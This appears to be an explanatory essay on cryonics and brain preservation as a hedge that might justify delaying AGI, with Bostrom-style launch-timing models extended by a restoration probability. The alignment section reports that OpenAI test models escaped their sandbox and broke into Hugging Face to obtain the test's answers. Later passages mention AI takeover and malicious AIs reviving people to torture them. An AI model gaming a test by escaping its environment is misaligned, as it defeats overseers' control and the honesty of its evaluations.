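# Cryonics and Brain Preservation as Hedges Against Dying Before Safe AGI

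## The argument and the terms it uses

Brain preservation is any procedure that fixes the structure of a brain at or near death so that later technology might restore the person. Its best-known form, cryonics, dates from the 1960s, and for most of its history its advocates presented it as a private bet on future medicine. In the 2020s, a few people who work on AI safety or on the brain gave it a second purpose. Some people accept a high risk of AI catastrophe because they, or people they love, will otherwise die before advanced AI can cure ageing and disease. The hedge argument is that if those people could be preserved now and restored later, they would lose less by waiting for safer AI, and the case for racing to build advanced AI would weaken.

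### The case for haste

About 170,000 people die every day, the great majority of them from illness. Some heads of AI companies think their technology could prevent most of these deaths. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote on X in August 2026 that curing most human disease would become possible in roughly five to ten years. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for AI that predicts the structure of proteins, said on *60 Minutes* in 2025 that AI might help cure all disease within a decade or so.

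If they are right, bringing the cures forward by a year could leave up to 60 million more people alive to use them, since someone who dies today gets nothing from a cure that arrives next year. Reaching that maximum would require the cures to cover nearly every cause of death and reach everyone at once. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the investor Marc Andreessen argued that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths that AI would have prevented, and that such deaths are a form of murder.

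The promise depends on AI more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. A system that could design and run its own experiments, and choose the next one better than the best biologists, might speed up medicine enormously, though nobody can say by how much.

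The trouble is alignment, the problem of building a system whose goals are the ones its makers intended. Engineers choose a way to score a modern AI's output, and training adjusts billions of internal numbers until the score goes up, so nobody writes the AI's goals into it line by line. The score is only a stand-in for what the engineers want. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws, the models escaped their sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, to get the test's answers. People who worry about alignment fear the same kind of failure in a system that nobody can stop, which might take control from humans for good or kill them all.

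The *cost of delay* is the deaths and lost benefits that occur because advanced AI arrives later than it could have. How much this matters depends on whose interests count. Someone who gives full weight to every generation that might ever live will usually accept a long wait for a small cut in the risk of extinction, since waiting loses some decades of benefits while extinction would lose everything that would have followed. A *person-affecting view* counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist anyway. On that view the yearly death toll matters a great deal, and a February 2026 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom showed how big a gamble it can seem to justify. The hedge argument is for people who hold something like this view or who simply want to live, since those who already favour waiting for the sake of future generations don't need it.

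### What preservation does, and two imagined ways back

Cryonics, as Daniel Story defines it in *Cryonics*, is the cryopreservation of legally dead people's bodies or brains in the hope that someone will reanimate them. In ordinary freezing, growing ice crystals would wreck the tissue, so practitioners fill it with antifreeze chemicals and cool it into a glass-like solid that contains no ice. This process is called vitrification. They then store the body or brain in liquid nitrogen at about −196 °C. The cryonics advocate Ralph Merkle says tissue does not deteriorate at that temperature, even over centuries.

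Chemical fixation instead uses aldehydes, a family of chemicals that includes the formaldehyde in embalming fluid, to bind a cell's proteins together and lock them in place. In aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, technicians fix the brain first, then add antifreeze and cool it. This preserves the brain's structure but ends its biological function. Nectome, a company that sells preservation using aldehydes, claims in *Less Dead* that its method preserves every cell and every synapse (the junction between two neurons) in enough detail to hold long-term memories, and that it keeps a body stable for hundreds of years in the cold. Because Nectome sells the procedure, these claims need checking against laboratory results.

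The argument assumes that preserving the brain's structure is enough to preserve a person's memories. Neurons stop firing within seconds when the brain loses its oxygen, and they can also stop under deep anaesthesia or in severe cold. People recover from all of these with their memories. Long-term memory therefore can't depend on continuous electrical activity, and the usual view is that it lies mainly in the pattern of connections between neurons. A complete map of those connections is called a *connectome*.

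*Questioning assumptions*, a case for the field by a scientist employed at Oregon Brain Preservation, mentions two technologies that might bring a preserved person back. One is molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines small enough to repair tissue molecule by molecule. Merkle hopes future doctors will use it to reverse the injury done by preservation and then restore the patient to good health. He adds that if they succeed, the patient was never dead, and today's doctors had made a wrong diagnosis. The other technology is *whole brain emulation*, in which a machine scans the preserved brain and a computer then runs a detailed model of it.

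The two routes require different things of the tissue and may have different outcomes for the patient. In *Brain Preservation and Personal Survival*, Alexandre Erler supports the aims of cryonics but argues for separate research into biological survival, because it is an open question whether a person survives by becoming an emulation.

Neither route exists. In Asterisk's *Brain Freeze*, a researcher who has spent a career developing cryopreservation techniques concedes that nobody can yet warm a frozen person and revive them, and that perhaps nobody ever will. The researcher claims only that present methods can reliably preserve memory "in an information-theoretic sense", meaning that the information is still in the tissue and could be read with good enough tools.

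### The argument step by step

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the hedge argument runs as follows.

1. For people now alive, the main cost of delaying AGI is that some of them will die before it comes.
2. Preservation could make those deaths reversible.
3. Enough people would use preservation, and believe in it, to change what they stand to lose by waiting.
4. Mortality carries real weight in decisions about how fast to build AGI.
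5. Therefore credible preservation would reduce the incentive to race.

Death statistics measure the loss in the opening premise, and formal models of when to launch AGI compare that loss with the risk of catastrophe. Death is nearly all of the harm from delay, but people who survive the delay also spend more years in illness and decline, and preservation does not give those years back.

Whether the deaths are reversible depends partly on what preserved brains retain, which researchers can examine in the laboratory. Preservation organisations' case files show how far real cases fall short of laboratory conditions. Surveys of neuroscientists and physicians provide informed opinion on reversibility, and philosophers dispute whether a restored person would be the one who died.

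Proponents also argue from consistency. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that an AI able to offer immortality could almost surely restore somebody from "an appropriately preserved brain". This has force against anyone who expects AI to reverse ageing in living bodies within a decade but dismisses preservation as fantasy. However, the argument rests on the assumption, contained in the word "appropriately", that the physical traces of memories are still there. If a trace is gone, an AI can't recover the memory, however skilled it is at repair.

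Sign-up numbers, public surveys and prices bear on the premise about use and belief. The evidence on how much mortality weighs in decisions about pace is what AI developers say and do, including whether they take steps to be preserved themselves.

The *restoration probability*, c, summarises what preservation contributes. It is the chance that someone who dies before AGI is preserved and later restored, given that AGI goes well. This condition is needed because an AI that killed everyone alive would presumably also destroy the people in storage, or leave nobody to revive them. Preservation therefore hedges against dying too early but offers almost no protection against the catastrophe itself, which is why the argument favours waiting over building AGI quickly and signing up for preservation as insurance.

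The traditional case for cryonics requires only that c be above zero, whereas the hedge argument requires c to be large enough to change how somebody ranks two policies on AI. Story gives the standard form of the traditional case, which holds that cryonics is a bet without risk because it leaves people at worst no worse off than if they had declined it, and at best far better off.

### Three versions

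How large is large enough depends on whom the argument addresses, and there are three quite different audiences.

*Saying the quiet part out loud* (2023), a post by the user disturbance on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, is unusually frank about one person's wish to live. The writer wants AGI to arrive "in the last possible moment" that still saves the writer and the writer's family and friends, with as much caution as that deadline allows and no more. In the comments, one reader imagined Bob, who gives cryonics a 10% chance of making him immortal and AI a 20% chance, with an 80% chance that AI destroys the world. On these numbers, Bob should back AI if he wants to live.

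Another commenter replied that this was the wrong comparison. What matters to Bob is how much *haste* adds to his chances, since AI may still arrive in his lifetime if the world waits. Some invented numbers show the difference. Say that waiting leaves Bob a 15% chance of living to see AI go well, and that preservation adds ten percentage points by covering futures in which he dies first. Waiting now gives him 25%, against 20% for haste. (Bob could also race and sign up, but he would gain less from signing up, having fewer years in which to die first.)

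Bob largely controls his own c but not his family's, and the wish in the post covers them too. One commenter had a 95-year-old grandfather in India, a doctor, who would not be persuaded. The commenter added that persuading him would have achieved nothing anyway, because facilities there stored only organs and eggs.

For the whole living population, that difficulty becomes the main one. A population's c is roughly its *uptake*, the share of dying people who are preserved, multiplied by the chance that preservation works for them. If that chance is 50% and 60 million people die during a year's delay, about 30 million of them could expect to come back if everybody used preservation. If only one in a hundred did, the number would be 300,000, and 99.5% of the loss of life would remain. Preservation can therefore give a person an excellent reason to prefer waiting for their own sake while hardly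 changing the total for humanity. Somebody who holds a person-affecting view and cares about everyone alive can accept every scientific claim made for preservation and still want AI soon, because most people won't sign up.

The argument can also be used in public debate to answer the claim that slowing down kills people. The reply is that the deaths need not be final, and that anyone who takes them seriously should fund preservation. This version can apply even if fear of death plays no part in AI companies' decisions, as long as they can cite the death toll as a reason. It requires an audience that finds preservation believable, because people who think cryonics is quackery will hear the reply as an evasion. It could also backfire, because the slogan "every death is an avoidable loss" works equally well for preservation and for building AGI as fast as possible.

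### Who has made the argument

An early written form of the argument dates from about spring 2023. Jason Crawford, who writes about technological progress, had posted a draft essay called *Wizards and prophets of AI* for comment, as he noted in *Jason's links and tweets, 2023-04-05*. Crawford took the risks of AI seriously but reminded readers that everyone dies eventually unless somebody cures ageing, and concluded, "proceed with caution. But proceed." In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter suggested cryonics as another way to deal with mortality. The commenter said that nobody knew whether it worked, but that finding out should be fairly easy. Researchers could learn to simulate individual *C. elegans*, a tiny worm with about 300 neurons, which would show what kind of information a preserved brain has to keep. They could then check whether current methods keep it. The commenter thought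 this was far less risky than building AGI quickly and would make waiting for safer AI "more palatable". The commenter proposed research and did not urge anyone to sign up for cryonics.

The idea evidently came up in conversation too. *Saying the quiet part out loud* reports that by November 2023 its author had heard only one argument for taking no risks at all with AI, which was that cryonics followed by certainly aligned AI is worth more in expectation than a chance of aligned AI within a lifetime. The post calls this argument very weak, "for obvious reasons". Its author gave some of these reasons in the comments: nobody understands how much information cryonic preservation loses, and a future society would have to want to revive old humans instead of making new ones.

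Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to a wider audience in 2025, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They offer three alternatives to people who would gamble on superintelligence for the sake of the dying: preservation, ordinary biomedical research, and narrow AI tools built for medicine. They criticize people who would risk everyone's life for their own immortality more harshly, but give them the same advice: "Sign up for brain preservation." They argue that it offers better odds than a rogue superintelligence would. This follows easily from their belief that superintelligence built in a hurry would kill everyone, because almost any c is higher than a chance near zero. A reader who puts the risk at 10% can't simply adopt their conclusion.

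Max Harms is an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In *Nectome*, an earlier study of the company of that name, Harms disclosed having bought two of its preservations and warned that a lifelong enthusiasm for cryonics was probably a source of bias. Nectome liked the study and hired Harms to write more. In the first commissioned essay, from June 2026, Harms considers whether preservation makes sense in several possible futures. If AI goes well but takes longer than the optimists expect, every extra year adds people whom preservation could save. If AI kills everyone, the preserved are lost along with the living. The essay presents the hedge as one benefit of preservation among several. Many who want to accelerate AI see superintelligence as the only way to save themselves or the world. Harms thinks that if preservation were normal,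 they would have another way, one with virtually no chance of accidentally causing extinction. Harms also concedes that anyone who can significantly reduce the risk of AI catastrophe for the price of a preservation should spend the money on that instead.

The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston published the fullest statement of the argument in August 2026, in an essay called *Brain Preservation as Existential Risk Reduction*. He too has a stake, because he writes *Preserving Hope*, the official newsletter of the Brain Preservation Foundation. Even the Cryonics Society, which found the essay unusually original, classes it as speculative commentary rather than a research result.

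Zeleznikow-Johnston starts from the daily death toll and grants that a person facing certain death may reasonably accept a large gamble, but he argues that the same gamble looks reckless when death is less certain. He suspects that money and power motivate the heads of AI companies more than fear of dying does, but "people are dying" is far easier to say in public than admitting a wish to control the most powerful technology ever built. He bases the odds that preservation will succeed on surveys in which the median neuroscientist gave a 40% chance that a well-preserved brain keeps its memories and the median doctor gave a 25% chance of eventual revival.

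He expects those figures to rise. Researchers trying to decode a memory from a preserved brain think they will succeed within five years, and emulations of a fly and then a mouse would make revival less hypothetical. He also takes the argument from consistency further than Yudkowsky and Soares do, since emulating a person from a well-preserved brain seems to him considerably easier than reversing ageing in a living body. He thinks that with a negligible fraction of the investment now going to Anthropic or OpenAI, preservation could help slow the AI race until the technology is safe to deploy.

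## What timing models imply when death before AGI can be hedged

Waiting for safer AI can lower the risk to people now alive, but some of them will die before it arrives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighed these two effects to calculate which launch date would give people now alive the most expected life. The calculation takes a person-affecting view. In the discussion under the paper's online version, he wrote that he would not argue for this view as the correct one, but that it could be part of a more complicated and more plausible view.

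### Surgery and the 97% threshold

Bostrom compares the choice to build superintelligence to that of a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, which several writers have made, because it suggests that people who decline to play are safe. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live some months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. Surgery might kill the patient, but if it works, it brings years of better health. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, at the risk of dying first.

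His simplest version leaves out the option of holding out. Superintelligence is launched now or never. The average person alive has about 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If the launch goes well, he supposes, medicine will hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which works out at a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everybody dies at once. Call the chance of that x. Launching then gives people more expected life whenever

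(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97.1%.

That number is easy to over-read because it depends on an enormous assumed gain in lifespan and on a choice between only two options, building superintelligence now or never. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would drop to 33%. And nearly everyone who wants to slow AI down wants to build it later, when it is safer, rather than never.

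### How long to wait

So the more useful model has a date in it. Bostrom uses four quantities:

- m₀, the yearly death rate before launch, is 1/40, or 2.5%.
- m₁, the yearly death rate after a successful launch, is 1/1,400.
- p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety work shrinks that chance. If a tenth of the remaining risk disappears each year, r = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

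After t years of waiting, the risk has fallen to p₀e^(−rt). The expected years of life for someone alive today are then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first part is the life people get before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive at the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. Waiting makes the launch safer but leaves fewer people alive for it. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), or now if the risk is already lower.

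If the starting risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a cut-off of 18.6%, which the risk reaches after 0.7 years. The best delay is 9.4 years at a starting risk of 50% and zero at 5%.

The longest delays are justified when safety improves at an intermediate rate. If the starting risk is 50% and half the remaining risk disappears each year, a delay of only 3.9 years is justified, because most of the risk is soon gone. If only 1% of the remaining risk disappears each year, no delay is justified, because large numbers of people would die while the risk barely fell.

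These dates are less exact than they look. In the 20% case, launching today gives an average of 1,120 expected years, and launching on the best date adds less than one year. Waiting 3.2 years instead of 0.7 would reduce the average by about 10 years, or under 1%. Someone who accepts all the model's assumptions could therefore favour a pause of several years with very little loss to the living, even if nobody ever restored a preserved brain.

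### Adding preservation

That formula treats anyone who dies before the launch as permanently dead. Bostrom never mentions cryonics or brain preservation in the paper. Zeleznikow-Johnston finds this odd in someone who has written about both preservation and uploading, and complains in a footnote that the paper sets such scenarios aside as "arcane". Bostrom does set aside "arcane" considerations and keeps to "mundane" ones, meaning those that most educated people would not find outlandish once they had granted the technology. But his list of arcane matters, which includes aliens, theology, infinite ethics, the idea that the world is a simulation, and bargains between superintelligences, doesn't mention preservation. Calling preservation arcane is therefore Zeleznikow-Johnston's reading, though the list does include digital minds, which an emulated person would be, and ends with an open "whatnot".

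One more term is enough to put preservation in. The term is not Bostrom's, and neither are the results calculated from it below.

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + [e^(−m₀t) + c(1 − e^(−m₀t))] · (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The square bracket now includes everyone who can benefit from a good launch, both the people still alive and the fraction c (the restoration probability) of those who have died and are restored. Setting c to zero gives the original formula.

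The extension assumes that a failed launch kills the people in storage along with everyone else, and that storage itself never fails. It also assumes that restored people get the same 1,400 years as the living, and that c stays the same however long the wait. The results below are for the 20% case, with risk falling by a tenth each year.

| Restoration probability (c) | Best delay | Risk accepted at launch |
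|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 years | 18.6% |
| 5% | 1.1 years | 17.8% |
| 25% | 3.2 years | 14.3% |
| 50% | 7.4 years | 9.2% |
| 100% | no launch date | – |

Raising c from zero to 5% justifies only five more months of waiting before launch, while raising it from 25% to 50% justifies more than four more years. At 50%, people would accept only half the risk they would accept without preservation. The effect grows with c because preservation offsets part of the loss from each death and also lets the dead benefit from whatever safety is gained by waiting. The benefit of waiting grows too. At c = 50%, launching after 7.4 years gives people an average of about 1,171 expected years, 51 more than launching today.

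The bottom row shows the formula breaking down. If restoration is certain, dying before the launch costs almost nothing, while the risk keeps shrinking and never quite reaches zero. Another year of waiting always looks worthwhile. (This happens at any c above 97.1%.)

In reality, other dangers limit how long it is worth delaying AGI. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end the civilisation that keeps the storage tanks cold, and preservation does not protect against that. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that kills the living and destroys everyone in storage. Even if restoration were certain, the best delay would be about 8.5 years. With a yearly chance of 0.1%, it would be about 33 years.

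Ordinary storage failures matter much less over delays this short. During a wait of 7.4 years, the average person who dies spends less than four years in storage before the launch. Losing 1% of those in storage each year would lower c from 50% to about 48%.

One reader of Bostrom's paper objected to the result for a different case, in which the starting risk is 50% and safety work removes only 1% of it a year. In the original model, launching at once is best, which the reader thought absurd if a superintelligence could probably recover preserved minds. That condition is about right, because the best choice changes when c is roughly 47%. Launching at once is still best below that value, but above it the best choice is to wait for centuries, by which time everybody now alive would be either in storage or lost.

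### When superintelligence never comes

In the launch-now-or-never choice, by contrast, preservation leaves the threshold at 97% if only a superintelligence could restore the dead. If one is never built, nobody in storage comes back, so preservation adds nothing to the "never" side.

It moves only if ordinary science could eventually do the job. Let c stand, for the moment, for the chance of being restored in a world without superintelligence. Never launching now gives each person 40 years plus c × 1,400, and launching is better only if

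x < 1 − 1/35 − c

At c = 25%, the threshold falls from 97% to about 72%. But this relies on the demanding assumption that ordinary science could cure ageing as well as revive the dead. If it could revive people but give them only another 40 years, the threshold would still be above 96%.

The hedge argument is therefore much stronger as a case for delaying superintelligence than for giving it up altogether. Many of its supporters expect AI to restore preserved people, and they can use that expectation to defend a delay as long as it eventually ends.

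### The dying, and everyone else

All of this assumes that everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. In reality the risk varies from person to person, and Bostrom points out that the best launch date varies with it. People who are old or ill have less time to wait, and people whose lives are going badly have less to lose, so both should want an earlier launch than someone young and comfortable. Giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the best date forward for the same reason.

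Preservation has to be very likely to work before it makes waiting better for people who would die during a pause. Consider a woman with a year to live, who would certainly die during any pause worth having. If AGI is launched today with a 20% risk, she has an 80% chance of surviving. If the world waits until the risk is 10%, her chance is c × 90%, where c is the probability that preservation works. She does better by waiting only if c is above about 89%. Even if the pause removed all the risk, c would have to be above 80%.

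The general condition for someone in her position is

c × (1 − later risk) > 1 − present risk

The more dangerous AI is today, the easier this condition is to satisfy. If the risk is 50% now and 10% later, she needs a c of about 56%. If it is 80% now and 10% later, 22% is enough. A very low c is enough if she thinks catastrophe is nearly certain, but if she puts the risk at 20%, she needs a higher c than almost anyone claims for preservation. So whether the hedge works for a dying person depends at least as much on her view of AI as on her view of cryonics.

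A c of 25% lengthens the best delay from 0.7 years to 3.2 because the best delay is based on the average outcome across everyone, and only about 8% of people die in 3.2 years. The other 92% get a safer launch and never need preservation. Someone who dies during the delay gives up an 80% chance for a much smaller one, so she is still worse off, although preservation reduces her loss.

For a whole population, c also depends on uptake. If the procedure worked half the time, c would be 25% if half of all dying people were preserved, 5% if one in ten were, and 0.5% if one in a hundred were. At 0.5%, the best delay would lengthen by about two weeks. With negligible uptake, the best delay for the population stays the same, however well the procedure works.

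### A world where almost nobody dies

The strongest evidence against expecting much from preservation comes from Bostrom's own later models. In one scenario, he assumes the death rate before launch falls to 1/1,400, the same as after a successful launch. That is better than perfect preservation, since people would stay alive while they waited. The best pause gets longer, but often not by much.

These more detailed models separate the period before anyone can build AGI from the pause between building it and deploying it widely. They assume that safety work goes fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers first have the real system to study, and then slows down. They also assume that life after AGI is twice as good as life now, that people are somewhat reluctant to gamble with their lifespans, and that a year of life counts for 3% less with each year it lies in the future.

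In one scenario AGI is available immediately. Safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. The table shows the best pause, first with today's death rate and then with the much lower one.

| Yearly death rate during the pause | Discount rate | Best pause, 20% starting risk | Best pause, 50% starting risk |
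|---|---|---|---|
| 1/40 | 3% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 1/40 | 1.5% | 1.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 1/1,400 | 3% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 1/1,400 | 1.5% | 5.1 years | 14.9 years |

Three of the four rows come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The second row applies the formulas in the paper's appendices to a case Bostrom leaves out, a low discount rate with today's death rate. He lowers the death rate first and then the discount rate as well, so his figures don't show the effect of lowering only the discount rate.

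By itself it has almost no effect on the length of the pause. With a 20% starting risk, a lower death rate alone has no effect either. Together they nearly quadruple the pause. Either change alone removes only one reason for hurrying, and the other reason is enough to keep the pause short.

The discount rate matters this much because it would favor an earlier launch even if nobody died. With today's death rate, each year of delay reduces the value of a good launch by about 2.5% through deaths and another 3% through discounting. Better life after AGI also favors launching earlier, since each year of pausing is a year spent in worse conditions. Bostrom notes that, for these reasons, it could still be best to launch AGI without an extremely long delay even if people stopped dying, as long as AI kept getting safer at a decent pace.

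The length of a worthwhile pause also depends on how quickly safety research progresses. In this scenario, the risk falls from 50% to about 26% in the first 1.3 years, but only to 20% over the following five. Pauses of 1.3 and 6.3 years recur in the results because progress slows at those points, making them natural places to stop. A hedge against death can make people more willing to wait, but it doesn't speed up safety research. If progress did not slow so soon, the same hedge would justify a longer pause.

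How soon it slows down is an assumption, which Bostrom supports with reasons but no measurements. This assumption is the part of the model that matters most to anyone who wants to use preservation to argue for a long moratorium.

### Racing to AGI and pausing afterwards

The hedge argument is mainly aimed at the race to build AGI. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until AGI exists and then pause briefly before deploying it. Preservation might affect these two stages differently.

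In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and 5% of the risk disappears each year until then. He finds that a planner who could skip those five years should do so and then pause for 1.3 years before launching, whether the starting risk is 20% or 50%. He does not repeat the calculation with a lower death rate. Rerunning his formulas with the same 3% discount rate but a death rate of 1/1,400 starting today gives the same result at 20% risk. At 50%, the planner should instead take the full five years and then pause for another 6.3.

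So fear of dying is only one reason for speed in this model. At moderate levels of risk, the main reason to reach AGI quickly is that the best safety research can't start until AGI exists. Someone who believes this will want to move fast even if everyone they love is safely preserved. But if it's doubtful, perhaps because companies in a race might skip the pause, there is a good reason to go slowly regardless of preservation.

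### Do years in storage count as waiting?

A person in storage doesn't get bored or grow impatient. That raises a question about discounting which doesn't come up for the living.

Bostrom uses the discount rate only for pure time preference, which means caring less about something simply because it happens later. The death rate already accounts for the risk of not being around to enjoy it. Under standard discounting, a year of life in 2080 is worth less than a year of life in 2040, whoever is living it. But if people discount distant years because they dislike waiting, that gives no reason to discount for the 50 years between a death in 2030 and a revival in 2080, since the person doesn't experience them.

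The 20% case can be worked out both ways, going back to the simpler model with one steady rate of safety progress. A 3% discount rate lengthens the best delay without preservation from 0.7 years to 2.6, because it shrinks the prize of living for centuries. Adding preservation gives these results:

- At c = 25%, the best delay is 4.9 years if storage time is discounted and 5.3 years if it isn't.
- At c = 50%, it is 7.4 years or 9.8 years.
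- At c = 100%, it is 12.3 years, or there is no launch date at all.

The puzzle hardly matters for anyone who thinks c is 25% or less. It becomes serious only when restoration is likely, and then both answers are uncomfortable. Discounting storage time implies that people's revival is worth less because of years they will never notice. Ignoring it implies that revival in ten thousand years is as good as revival in ten, provided storage doesn't fail. A person deciding for themselves might reasonably ignore storage time. A government probably can't, because it also has to consider the living, who do notice the wait, and the relatives of people in storage.

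### Cryonics or longevity medicine?

Bostrom later discussed cryonics in reply to readers of the paper. He agreed that progress in cryonics would lengthen the best timeline to AGI for people now alive, and said that progress in longevity medicine would be better still. He thought there was a decent chance that existing preservation methods worked and had done so for decades. In his view, the problem was that almost nobody used them. People are also put off because being suspended means dropping out of society for an unknown time.

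Longevity medicine has the opposite problem. People would readily use it if it were cheap enough, but technical progress has been slow. Bostrom suggested that AI short of superintelligence might speed up that progress, which would be another reason to pause late rather than early.

In the paper, Bostrom explains why such medicine could matter even before it arrived. If people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, most of them could expect to be alive in 50 years, and it might make sense to put off AGI until then. Their risk of dying during those 50 years of safety research would be lower than the risk over ten years at today's rates. Preservation could work the same way. People who were confident that a good procedure would be available by the time they needed it could be more patient about AGI today.

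Another reader complained that the paper never estimates how likely any of this is. Bostrom models safety progress in detail, with eight scenarios, four stages and a system of repeated tests. He concedes that life extension without superintelligence could push the launch date back considerably, and he shows what would follow if it happened, but he gives no probability that it will. When pressed, he pointed to his remarks on cryonics and longevity medicine and apologised that they included no numbers.

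The complaint is fair, and it applies more strongly to preservation, which the paper leaves out. A full answer would assign a probability to each level of c, accounting for how many people would use preservation, and average the results over those levels. Because the best delay grows faster than c, a small chance of very good and widely used preservation could matter more than a near certainty of poor and rarely used preservation. But it would matter immediately only if people could tell in advance which kind they would get.

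## Arguments over whether preservation is a real substitute for living until AGI

The timing calculations assume that a restored person benefits as much as someone who lives until AGI, and they use a single parameter, c, to account for everything that could go wrong before restoration. Critics doubt that it is so simple, because the preserved person still has to survive the launch of AGI, someone else must be able and willing to revive them, and the person who wakes must be the same person who died.

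### Storage is no shelter from a failed launch

Harms concedes that people in storage would share the fate of the living in an AI catastrophe, and so does Cryonics Magazine (2024), which the cryonics organisation Alcor publishes. The magazine divides the likely futures into "Deliverance" and "Doomsday", and predicts that anyone who wakes from storage will wake into Deliverance.

If the risk at launch is 10%, someone alive that day has a 90% chance of a good outcome. Someone in storage whose preservation has a 50% chance of working (c) has a 45% chance, and even perfect preservation would only raise that to 90%. The remaining 10% is the danger from the AI itself, which only safer AI can reduce.

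A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* found it ironic that Bostrom's argument also supports cryonics if the chance that AI kills everyone is replaced with the chance that cryonics fails, and without "possibly murdering everyone". The comparison is partly right, because a failed preservation affects only one person who would have died anyway, while a failed launch kills billions of people who never agreed to the gamble. But it omits the AI risk that the preserved person still faces. If preservation works half the time and the later launch carries a 10% risk, the chance of failure is 55%, not 50%.

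Harms mentions some strange exceptions, such as an AI that displaces humanity but might keep stored brains as historical records or to trade with aliens who want to meet us. Harms doesn't put much hope in these scenarios, and they add almost nothing to c.

Harms says a body fixed with aldehydes could last indefinitely at temperatures found in Arctic permafrost, so it could survive a power grid failure or the end of Nectome itself. That would help after disasters short of extinction, such as a war or an AI's failed attempt to seize control.

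Another commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doubted that civilisation could keep cryonics going for decades without a catastrophe. The commenter opposed rushing to AGI but thought it unfair to dismiss risky strategies in favour of a safer one that "clearly isn't going to work". If the risk of such a catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of one during a 7.4-year wait is about 7%. That risk is serious, but it also threatens the living, so it counts against waiting in general more than against preservation.

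### If only superintelligence can wake them

People who want AGI for its cures might, if they chose preservation, want it for revival instead. AndyMcKenzie, who argues for brain preservation on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks AGI will very likely arrive before brain emulation. In the same collection of exchanges, *All of AndyMcKenzie's Comments + Replies*, Matthew Barnett goes further and expects AI to beat humans at almost any cognitive task by the time anyone can simulate a human brain. If they are right, preserved people will probably need AGI to be revived.

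People in storage would still want AGI, but they wouldn't need it by any particular date. Without preservation, a man with two years to live will die too soon if AGI takes three. Once he is preserved, further delay doesn't harm him as long as the storage lasts, so he has good reason to prefer a safe launch in 2060 to a risky one in 2040.

Yudkowsky and Soares would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds, but they call the choice between "now" and "never" a false one. They also suggest that ordinary medical science might eventually revive preserved people. They address their argument from consistency to people who expect miracles from AI, and it doesn't commit Yudkowsky and Soares to the view that only superintelligence could make revival possible.

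The reply is convincing about the man in storage, but his widow, unlike him, still has a say in how fast people build AGI. If she is 75 and has made no arrangements to be preserved herself, she has as much reason to hurry as he once had, and she also hopes to see him again. People will lose this reason to hurry only when they can count on preservation for themselves and for those they love.

In the exchanges with AndyMcKenzie, a user called Frank_R worried that if many patients were waiting for whole brain emulation, society might push the technology forward without thinking hard enough about its dangers. On the other hand, people who expected to live for millennia might plan further ahead. Frank_R couldn't tell which effect would be stronger, and nobody else can at present. A related worry is that the wish to live forever, which draws people to cryonics, also draws them to racing toward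 AGI.

### Waking to something worse than death

Story argues that preservation could lead to something much worse than staying dead. He defines a Trap Situation as one in which a person's life has permanently stopped being worth living and the person can't end it. Future humans or a superintelligent AI might wake people from the past to experiment on them, without caring how much it hurt. Or a company might run uploaded minds in a virtual world at 10,000 times normal speed and forbid them to leave because they were profitable. If the company stayed in business for 50 years, a bored resident would endure 500,000 years there.

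Story doesn't claim that either outcome is likely. A realistic possibility is enough to refute the claim that cryonics is a risk-free bet. He also rejects the usual reply that anyone who dislikes the future can kill themselves, because people caught in a trap, by definition, can't.

AndyMcKenzie replies that the fear of a cruel AI uploading people by force is mostly a general argument against life extension, medicine and having children. Such an AI could also upload the living, and would have little reason to target only the dead. Frank_R answers that a war or a robot uprising might kill most of the living in ways that made uploading impossible, while leaving brain banks intact. People already preserved can't protect themselves, but a terminally ill person who fears the future can choose cremation.

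Frank_R's point shows that being preserved isn't quite equal to taking a malaria drug. Someone who takes the drug gets decades to watch events and change course, while someone in storage gives up that control to whoever holds the body.

According to Harms, Nectome's clients can specify which world events would make survival too risky, and Nectome will follow instructions to cremate them if that is necessary to keep their remains from a malicious AI. This could work if things went wrong slowly and visibly. Staff would have to be alive and in charge of the building. They would also have to be sure enough of the danger to destroy a client for good, since a false alarm would kill someone who might have lived for centuries. An AI that took control in a day or hid its intentions would leave them no chance to act.

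How much this fear should matter depends on how bad a terrible revival would be. Frank_R's very subjective guess was a 10% chance that AI causes extinction and a 1% chance of something worse. If a person has a c of 25%, and everyone in storage is revived in the worst futures, the chance of a good revival is 25% of the remaining 89%, or about 22%, against a 1% chance of a terrible one. Preservation is still the better choice unless the terrible revival would be more than 22 times as bad as the good one would be good. Many people would say that centuries of torture are easily that bad. For them cremation makes sense, though it leaves them without a hedge.

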